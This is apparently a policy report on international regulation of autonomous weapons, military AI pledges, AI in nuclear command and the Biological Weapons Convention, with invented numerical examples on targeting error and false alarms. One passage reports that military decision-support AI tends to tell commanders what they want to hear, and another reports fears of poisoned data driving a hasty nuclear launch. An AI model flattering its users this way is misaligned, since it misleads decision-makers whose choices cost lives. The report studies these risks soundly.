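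### Which weapons to ban and which to limit

Most states that want new rules favour a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. Both tiers build on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions before they attack.

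The December 2025 draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully. It would also have banned using autonomous weapons where the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. These bans mostly restate existing law, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful. Stating them in a text that every member accepted would still have been useful. Brazil regretted that the September report did not recognise the point about unforeseeable effects.

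The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers any system that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, a phrase that also appears in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and software that recognises the shape of a person with a rifle may well miss this. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

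Weapons in the second tier would remain legal if people kept enough control over them. The ICRC and many campaigners call this meaningful human control. The December draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the September report uses control and human judgement. Delegations spent a lot of time on these phrases, but the practical requirements are in the measures that accompany them. Under the December draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy or disable itself, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without them.

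### Two hours over a valley

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an artillery unit releases one over a valley ten kilometres across. The munition has no radio link after launch. It searches for self-propelled howitzers, which are large guns on tracks, and destroys itself if it finds none within two hours.

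The munition counts as an autonomous weapon because the unit chose the class of target but the munition will choose the individual gun. The December draft would not ban it outright, since someone could use it lawfully, for instance against an enemy battery in an otherwise empty desert. The ICRC's extra ban would not cover it either, because the munition's target profile describes vehicles, even though their crews would die. If the unit loaded a profile of armed people instead, the ICRC's proposal would ban the weapon, while under the December draft its legality would depend on the circumstances.

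The limits on target type are fairly easy to meet. Lawyers call a howitzer a military objective by nature, meaning that it is always military, but a bus carrying troops may be back on its civilian route by the time the munition arrives. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but it had been removed by July 2026.

Time and place are harder because the draft set no maximum for either, and two hours is long enough for a column of refugees to enter the valley. The risk of a wrong strike depends on what else is in the search area as well as on the software's accuracy. In an invented example, the software recognises 95 per cent of howitzers and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for howitzers. If the munition passes over 5 howitzers and 195 other vehicles, it will on average match 4.75 howitzers and 3.9 other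 vehicles, so the chance that it hits the wrong vehicle is 3.9 out of 8.65, or about 45 per cent. If the unit confines it to a corner of the valley with 5 howitzers and only 15 other vehicles, the average number of false matches falls to 0.3 and the chance of a wrong strike to about 6 per cent.

A commander can make the same weapon much safer or much more dangerous by choosing where to send it. This is a good argument for limits on use as well as on design. It also explains why Brazil minded losing the language on reliability, because without realistic tests nobody knows whether the error rate is 2 per cent or 20 per cent.

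Nobody can stop the munition once it is in the air. It would still have met the December draft on this point, because the draft asked for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism, and said only that states "should" take these measures. A stricter rule would require a working radio link throughout, but an enemy can jam the link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Overall, the two-hour munition would probably have complied with the draft in a valley that the unit knew to be nearly empty of civilians but not in a populated one, and the commander alone would have made that judgement.

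### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

The members approved a draft final document that gives the expert group a mandate to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news service JURIST. At the end of that period, the group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one, under which the group produced only elements of an instrument. But the members put off deciding whether the instrument should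 be binding, the question that divides them most, and any one of them will still be able to block a treaty when they return to it.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the deal proof that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". A diplomat from a country that wants new law found it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

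The United States had praised the September report, especially its definition and its paragraphs on human judgement. It asked for several more years of talks, more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. At the conference it favoured voluntary norms over a treaty. The technical questions are real, but a long schedule also suits a government that wants to shape the text without taking on a legal duty.

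Russia went further and said it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also called the CCW the best possible platform and said talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia risks little by favoring the CCW, because it can block any decision there.

China said less than either. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate everyone could accept, which left it free to take either side later. India wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

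The large European powers also differed. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but offered to work on whatever could win consensus. Germany spoke of "a meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus and build on the report, and did not ask for a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria had argued in September that another round of deliberation would not solve what the group had failed to solve in its last week. Panama suggested that if states renewed the old mandate, the group should meet for no more than five days a year, since it would only be repeating itself.

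### 163 votes and one objection

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. One of them, resolution 79/62, led to consultations in New York that were also open to states outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is about 84 per cent of the UN's members. But a month later in Geneva, a handful of opponents kept the word "binding" out of the mandate.

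The contrast is less damning than campaigners suggest, because voting for a non-binding resolution commits a state to little. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a figure that is still large but well below the 163 votes for the resolution, and JURIST describes the 98 as including states that are merely open to negotiating a binding instrument.

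The consensus rule has also led the United States, Russia and China to accept a common definition of autonomous weapons and a principle that humans must exercise judgement and control over them. A majority could have quickly written a stronger text without their agreement, but the three governments could then have ignored it. Their agreement required the cuts of September 2026.

### Whether existing law is enough

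Russia holds that existing law is enough, and its starting point is sound. International humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including future ones, and prohibits indiscriminate attacks whether a person or a program picks the target. Russia also says autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. That may be true in some cases, since a more precise weapon can spare bystanders, but Russia gave no evidence for it at the September meeting.

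The law relies on human judgement but does not say how long before a strike a person may exercise it. In the example of the valley, a commander decides at noon that an attack would be lawful, and the munition strikes at two. One army might accept a gap of two hours and another a gap of two days, and both could say in good faith that they follow the law. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

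The American position supports this objection, perhaps more than Washington intends. The US delegation said the group needed more time to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state must review a modified weapon. That work would be unnecessary if the rules were already clear. An agreed interpretation could fill the gap without a treaty, provided states kept to it.

States are not all bound by the same existing law. Türkiye put on record that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks and the duty to review new weapons. It said the report's "must" sentences apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. The United States has not ratified the protocol either. The law of war also does not apply to ordinary policing, where the ICRC fears that weapons built to target people would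 appear next.

Existing law is probably enough to condemn the worst uses after the fact, but it is much less helpful to a commander deciding beforehand what is allowed. The case for a new rule is strongest for weapons that target people, where the ICRC's proposed ban would replace a difficult judgement with a simple rule.

### Checking the software

Two drones can look identical even if only one needs a person's approval to attack. The difference may be a single setting, or a software update installed that morning. Satellites, which can count launchers, cannot detect this difference. An inspector who read a drone's code would not know what it was running a few days later, and the wreckage may not show whether anyone approved the strike.

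The definition makes this harder because it depends on what a weapon can do. A remote-controlled drone with a camera and a good processor may need only a software update to attack by itself, so an inspector would have to check a very large number of drones.

Governments are also unwilling to show each other their weapons' code. Türkiye said that nobody should read the report as requiring it to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Other governments have good reason to agree, because a rival that knew a weapon's target profile could fool the weapon with decoys or disguised vehicles.

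The proposed measures are therefore much weaker than inspection. Each state would review its own weapons for legality. The United States and India suggested that states exchange information on their national practice, which might build some confidence, but each government would choose what to reveal. Records of who set a weapon's targets and when it attacked would be more useful, at least for investigating a suspected crime. The language on traceability, which could have supported such records, was among the cuts that Brazil regretted.

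A rule can still be useful without inspectors. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has none, and armies have largely kept to it, but few had much use for these weapons. Autonomous drones are valuable, especially where jamming makes remote control unreliable, so armies would be more tempted to cheat. A ban on targeting people might hold up better than limits on how long and over what area a weapon can operate, because a pattern of strikes on individuals leaves more evidence than a drone that flew for three hours instead of two.

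### Leaving the consensus rule behind

Some observers and former military officials say states should be ready to start a new process outside the CCW. Governments have done this twice before. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only on partial limits for anti-personnel landmines, so Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, less than a year later, and 122 states signed it that December. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, members did not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Norway opened its own talks in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

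The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated quickly because reluctant powers could not block them, but those powers, among them the United States, Russia, China and India, have joined neither. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty and more than 110 joined the one on cluster munitions, and members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, moved to leave the landmine treaty.

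Autonomous weapons are a less promising subject than mines for a separate treaty outside the CCW. Mines were an old technology that many armies could give up without much loss, and officials could count and destroy them. Autonomy is new, armies expect to need more of it, and it is partly software, which is harder to count and destroy. Singapore argued in September that a binding instrument without the states that lead in these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". Even South Africa, which wants binding negotiations, cautioned against moving them out of the CCW. Advocates of a separate treaty can reply that it would at least bind its own members and might make the weapons harder to sell. They could also use the threat of one to put pressure on the CCW talks. Brazil has already said that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

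If a single objection stops a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028, its supporters could take the text to the UN General Assembly for a vote. American, Russian and Chinese lawyers would already have spent years negotiating that text. Supporters of a treaty to regulate the arms trade did this in March 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the end of a UN conference. The General Assembly adopted the treaty within a week by 154 votes to 3. China joined it in 2020, but Russia never has, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

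## Military AI and nuclear command: pledges and resolutions

The Geneva talks leave out a great deal of the AI that armed forces use before an attack. This software sorts satellite images and intercepted calls, compares plans for moving a brigade, warns of incoming missiles and recommends targets, but a person still makes the decision, at least formally. Palayer and Bruun (2025) call such programs decision support systems in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Governments gave these systems little attention before 2023, and reports of their use in Gaza and Ukraine made the subject more urgent.

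The texts states have written on military AI in general since 2023 are all non-binding: three summit documents, an American-led declaration and several UN General Assembly resolutions.

### Two minutes per target

Suppose an army is looking for rocket crews in a city. Drones film the streets while other sensors record phone signals and radio calls. Software combines these records, linking each man to his phone and the building where he sleeps in a single entry. It then scores each entry by how closely it matches the habits of known crew members, such as visits to a launch site. High-scoring entries go onto a list with a location, an estimate of the civilians nearby and a suggested weapon. An officer reads each entry and approves or rejects the strike.

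Before the army had the software, its analysts prepared 10 targets a day. The officer who approved the strikes worked eight hours a day, which allowed 48 minutes for each target, enough to watch the video and ask an analyst where a claim came from. The software prepares 240 targets a day, which leaves two minutes for each. The army has not removed anyone from the process, and the officer still approves every strike.

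In this invented case, 1 in 10 of the analysts' targets was wrong, and the officer caught 80 per cent of the mistakes, so the army made about one mistaken strike every five days. The software halved the share of wrong targets to 1 in 20, but in two minutes the officer catches only 20 per cent of them. Of the 12 wrong targets on each day's list, 9 or 10 get through. The share of strikes that are mistaken has therefore risen from about 2 to 4 per cent. Because the army also strikes far more often, it makes 48 times as many mistaken strikes as before.

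Officers face pressures besides lack of time. An officer who has agreed with the software fifty times in a row will probably agree again, and has to justify only a rejection. Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval commander who studies military AI, warned in 2025 that these systems tend to give users the answers they want to hear. A commander under pressure may then accept an answer that confirms an existing belief, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025).

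Palayer and Bruun cite a report in The Guardian that Israel used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. Israel's military has disputed such accounts and describes the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot verify either account because the records that would show how long officers spent on each target are secret.

The danger comes mostly from commanders who use the software's extra speed to strike more often. An army could instead keep its old pace of 10 targets a day and use the software to check them, for instance by looking for a school next door. A rule to address the danger would set a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per officer.

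### Summits and an American declaration

None of the pledges sets limits of that kind. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The States that endorsed its short Call to Action agreed that it is important to use military AI responsibly, and the summit led to a commission of experts. The second summit, hosted by South Korea in September 2024, produced a 20-point Blueprint for Action. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026.

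The Seoul blueprint is the most useful of the summit texts for an officer with two minutes to decide, because it explicitly covers decision support. Its endorsers accept that humans remain responsible and accountable, that people should have "appropriate" involvement, and that users should be able to understand, explain and trace what the software produces. They also stress the need to prevent AI from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. The A Coruña text repeats much of this and adds more on testing, risk assessment and clear chains of command.

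The United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI at the Hague summit. The declaration's ten principles give more practical instructions than the summit texts do. Endorsing states should define each system's purpose, test it rigorously for that use, train its operators and keep auditable documentation. They should also review systems for legality, put senior officials in charge of oversight, reduce unintended bias and make sure that a person can override the system.

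Few states endorsed the first version, partly because some governments thought its clause on nuclear command would legitimise nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the clause and issued a revised text in November 2023, which had 58 endorsements by the end of 2024, according to Palayer and Bruun. The endorsing states first met in March 2024 and formed three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight, to exchange practices and develop technical standards.

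| Text | Support | Who stayed out or opposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel; Russia had no invitation | An expert commission |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | 63 states, including the United States | China, India, Israel; Russia had no invitation | No reports on compliance |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of some 85 states present | The United States, China | No reports on compliance |
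| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by the end of 2024 | China, Russia | Meetings and working groups |
| Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | 159 votes | Russia and North Korea opposed; 5 abstained | A report on states' views |
| Assembly resolution 80/58, 2025 | 167 votes | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed; 5 abstained | A three-day meeting and a summary |

No outside body reports on whether any state keeps these promises. The working groups come closest to providing a check, because officials need to have testing rules before they can explain them to foreign colleagues. But each state chooses what to tell the others.

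### Resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also brought a resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024. It affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. Russia objected that the text would fragment existing talks, used unclear terms and reflected the views of a group that did not include all states. The last objection has some merit, since the organisers had excluded Russia from the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine.

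Only 31 states submitted views for the Secretary-General's June 2025 report, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) suggests that states have less capacity to address military AI in general, or at least less developed positions on it. The states that replied hoped for greater precision and fewer errors than humans make, but worried about shorter times for targeting decisions, miscalculation and the loss of human control. Some added that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could undermine more inclusive ones.

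António Guterres recommended a dedicated process at the UN, open to all states. The Assembly's second resolution, in December 2025, arranged a smaller, informal exchange in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), it was the first such gathering under UN auspices. Its only required product was a factual summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

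The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but, under a new administration, voted against its successor a year later. Its *Explanation of vote* said the text risked starting down the path to "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American soldiers. Such control is hard to find in the resolution, which arranged three days of talks. The same statement welcomed talks outside the UN with other nations, yet the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña text a few months later.

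China has done nearly the reverse. It stayed out of the Seoul blueprint and the American declaration but did not vote against or abstain on either UN resolution, which fits its general preference for the UN. As a result, texts from either kind of forum now tend to lack the support of one of the two governments whose military AI matters most.

### False alarms and shorter deadlines

A state's nuclear command, control and communications consist of the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the people and computers that assess it, and the links that carry an order to a missile or submarine crew. AI could help with any of these tasks. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

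False alarms are a hard problem even for very accurate software, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a program checks for missiles once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the program will raise a false alarm roughly every two years. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm to date would have been false. Developers also have no recordings of a real attack to train the program on, so they have to rely on simulations.

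An enemy might also cause the error on purpose. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes experts' fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" a command system and lead to a hasty launch.

Faster software could make war less likely by giving a leader several more minutes to think. But if a rival fears that the other side can now decide and strike sooner, it may shorten its own procedures, leaving both with less time and raising the risk of escalation. AI that tracks submarines or mobile launchers could have a similar effect, because a government whose missiles can be tracked may believe it must use them early or lose them. A rule about command systems would not cover that danger, because tracking software need not be part of one. Researchers are still working out which uses matter most, and the question came up at an event that SIPRI (2026) held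 with Sweden at the UN in October.

### The vote on nuclear command

Mexico took the issue of AI in nuclear command to the UN General Assembly in 2025. In the main clause of its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, though it has no power to compel states to comply. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to inform other states of how they apply them. That reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security".

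The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

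France, Britain and the United States did not defend letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their only stated objection, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) on behalf of all three, was that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. Japan abstained for a similar reason. Switzerland voted in favour but agreed that the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought the passage on malfunctions and intrusion confused the general weaknesses of computers with those specific to AI.

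The stated objection seems too small to explain a vote against the resolution, which does mention benefits, though only for verifying disarmament. The resolution's scope is a likelier reason. The three governments repeated a pledge to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which lets each of them judge which actions are critical. The resolution covers the whole command system and invites other states to ask how each government keeps its pledge. It also presents human control as a temporary measure until the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, a goal these governments share in principle but pursue on their own terms.

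These differences in wording would matter in a crisis. If a program read the radar data, concluded that an attack was under way and recommended a response, a president could approve it eight minutes later without breaking a promise that humans control "the decision to use nuclear weapons", the wording that China and the United States agreed on in 2024. But this would probably break the Western pledge, because no person would have taken part in the assessment informing the decision. The word "informing" in that pledge therefore protects against more than it seems to, and a future text would do well to keep it.

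Egypt supported the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear states to "turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Two years earlier, the nuclear clause in the American declaration had instead put off states that did not want to help legitimise nuclear weapons. Governments on both sides say they want humans in control, but they have not found a way to write this down without also taking a position on nuclear weapons.

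*Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (Periódico Zócalo, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for keeping those weapons under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

### A centre that all five powers fund

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous body within the UN, set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026. It is the UN's first permanent platform on the subject. Robin Geiss, who heads the institute, said that all five major nuclear powers had contributed money, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). None of the five had voted for Mexico's resolution, and the United States had promised to reject any UN attempt to control AI. They may find the centre easier to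 support because it can do research and hold meetings but cannot vote on anything.

The institute planned to launch a forum on military AI at the centre on 22 October, with participants from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. The centre is also consulting defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors on voluntary guidelines for industry, reasoning that a company's design choices largely determine whether a military system is predictable and can operate within the law. Another project deals with armed groups, which Geiss said already use AI to plan operations.

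UNIDIR and Microsoft had tried something similar in 2024, a roundtable of experts from China, Russia, the United States and smaller countries such as Namibia and Ecuador. One participant, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said a year later that such platforms have trouble with funding. Money from five rival governments should help, and makes it harder for any one of them to dismiss the centre as an opponent's project. But a centre that depends on all five may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass one of them.

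### What the pledges are worth

The best argument for pledges is that they spread good practice. Many armed forces will buy this software from foreign companies without having anyone who knows how to test it or what to ask the seller. The Secretary-General received few replies, which suggests that many do need help. For them, the ten principles of the American declaration are a reasonable first checklist, and a working group is an easy way to learn from armies that have already made mistakes. Allies that plan operations together also have their own reasons to want similar rules.

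Supporters also argue that pledges bring in military powers that would refuse a treaty. This was true in The Hague, where the United States and China endorsed the same text. China did not endorse the Seoul text, and neither country endorsed the one in A Coruña. The texts had not become any stricter, so soft terms were not enough to keep the states that matter most. The American reversal came with a change of government and may not last, but rivals have little reason to rely on a pledge that depends on an election.

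The argument against pledges is that nobody can check whether states keep them. The army in the example could endorse the Seoul blueprint in good faith, because its officer is accountable and trained, approves every strike, and can see the score that explains each recommendation. The army itself judges whether two minutes counts as "appropriate" involvement. If it later cut the time to one minute, no other state would know.

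Compliance with these pledges is even harder to verify than compliance with limits on autonomous weapons, which may at least leave wreckage. A recommendation system runs on servers far from the front, and a strike looks the same whether an officer considered it for an hour or a few seconds. The pledges therefore have some value among allies but very little between rivals, who would have to assume that the other side is moving as fast as it can.

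States could still write better pledges. A promise to publish a policy on AI in nuclear command is easy to check because others can see whether the document exists, and Mexico's resolution rightly calls for one. For targeting, a state could promise to record how long each review took and how often officers rejected a recommendation, and to show those figures to its own parliament or an ally. An officer who rejected 1 target in 240 would then have to explain why, and the figures would reveal nothing about the software to an enemy.

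## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors

A binding treaty can be as hard to verify as a voluntary pledge. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons and has 189 parties, according to The Washington Times (2025), but it has no inspectors. AI may make these weapons easier to build, and in September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to catch anyone building them.

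### A ban that depends on purpose

The convention's parties may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. The ban covers germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment for delivering them in war. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, for example, but not to make weapons. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of biological weapons in war, and the parties agree that the convention does too.

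Because the ban depends on purpose, it applies to a virus newly designed with AI as fully as to those known in 1972. But compliance is hard to check because much biological work is dual-use, meaning the same equipment and skills serve peaceful and hostile ends. An inspector who finds a fermentation tank still has to work out what it is for. Counting stocks doesn't help much either, since a government can destroy a culture before a visit and regrow it afterwards from a small sample.

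The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text. It nevertheless employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme, partly disguised as a civilian drug industry.

In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. The risk to secrets was real, but inspections can be useful without catching every cheat. In the example of Arden and Belmont, a small chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when there is little to gain from it. Most governments probably see little to gain from biological weapons, which are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own people.

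### Reports, complaints and four officials

The parties are supposed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. By early December, 117 parties, or about 62 per cent, had submitted reports for 2025, the sixth record year in a row, according to CBW Events (2025). Nobody checks the reports, and a state with a secret programme would leave it out.

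A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations and then complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. Arms Control Today (2024) recounts that the Council rejected the charges and only China voted with Russia. The Council can order an investigation, but the veto makes one unlikely against a permanent member or its close allies.

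The convention's secretariat has four full-time staff. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would raise that to seven. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has a permanent inspectorate.

### What AI changes

States with money and trained scientists could build biological weapons long before AI. The newer fear is that AI will help small groups and lone attackers, whom the convention reaches only through their own governments' laws. AI may also help experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before.

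CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support weapons development, and described five cases. AI companies may not be able to tell from chatbot conversations whether a scientist is working on a weapon or a vaccine, which is the same dual-use problem that inspectors would face.

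How much AI helps beginners seems to depend on whether they are at a desk or in a laboratory, and at a desk it helps a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the rest had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of questions that experts also answered, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could.

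The results in a laboratory were much weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Both worked in the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, without a teacher or written instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

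Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group did about 1.4 times as well as the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Too few participants finished for the trial to settle the question. Its main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The models tested are also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the AI had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. Some of the novices' trouble therefore came from bad instructions rather than a lack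 of manual skill. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience in the laboratory was never a reliable defence. The AI of mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help in the laboratory, and current models probably give more.

### An AI system to verify the ban

In his 58-minute speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump spent less than two minutes on biological weapons. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had resisted talks on verification since 2001. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the speech as a political opening. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, is more sceptical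 and points out that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included "What exactly is AI?" among the discussion questions. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early, trace their source and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea at the December talks, and little of substance seems to have followed in 2026.

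Some of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible. Software could compare the yearly reports with scientific papers, patents, customs records, satellite images and disease data. If a country reported no work on a toxin, but its scientists suddenly stopped publishing on it while a state company imported unusual equipment, a program might detect the pattern long before four officials did. Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts political and technical obstacles but identifies uses of AI worth testing within the treaty.

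A suspicious pattern still would not reveal what the company is making, since it may have bought the equipment to produce insulin. To find out, someone has to enter the building, take samples, read the production records and question the staff. Much of the data would also come from the government under suspicion. In an essay for the US National Defense University, DiEuliis warns that AI could itself be used to hide activity and distort data. Russia and China would also be unlikely to accept an accusation based on a system that the United States had built and trained.

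### Two hundred false alarms

Violations are rare, so an AI verification system would have the same trouble with false alarms as missile-warning software. Suppose the world has 10,000 laboratories that could do banned work, and 5 of them do it. An AI system correctly flags 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the innocent laboratories. On average it flags

0.9 × 5 = 4.5 violators and 0.02 × 9,995 ≈ 200 innocent laboratories.

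The chance that a flagged laboratory is guilty is 4.5 out of about 204, or roughly 2 per cent. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the system would still flag 10 innocent laboratories, and about two alarms in three would be false. Confirming that accuracy would also be hard, because there are few known violations to test the system on.

Even the first version would be valuable to inspectors, who could visit about 204 laboratories instead of 10,000 and would have a good chance of finding most of the violators. If no one can inspect the laboratories, each alarm is only an accusation. About 98 in 100 of these accusations would be wrong, so a guilty government could easily dismiss a correct one as another mistake.

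### The talks on verification

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, which put verification back on the agenda after two decades of deadlock. The group decides by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027. Its draft report of October 2025 proposed a second working group, on compliance and verification, but did not propose inspections. The second group would consider site visits, mandatory declarations, investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would report to the following review conference, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special one sooner.

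States have struggled to agree even on this. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, less than a year after Trump promised to lead the convention's enforcement. States also disagree about export controls. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes how some want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse it.

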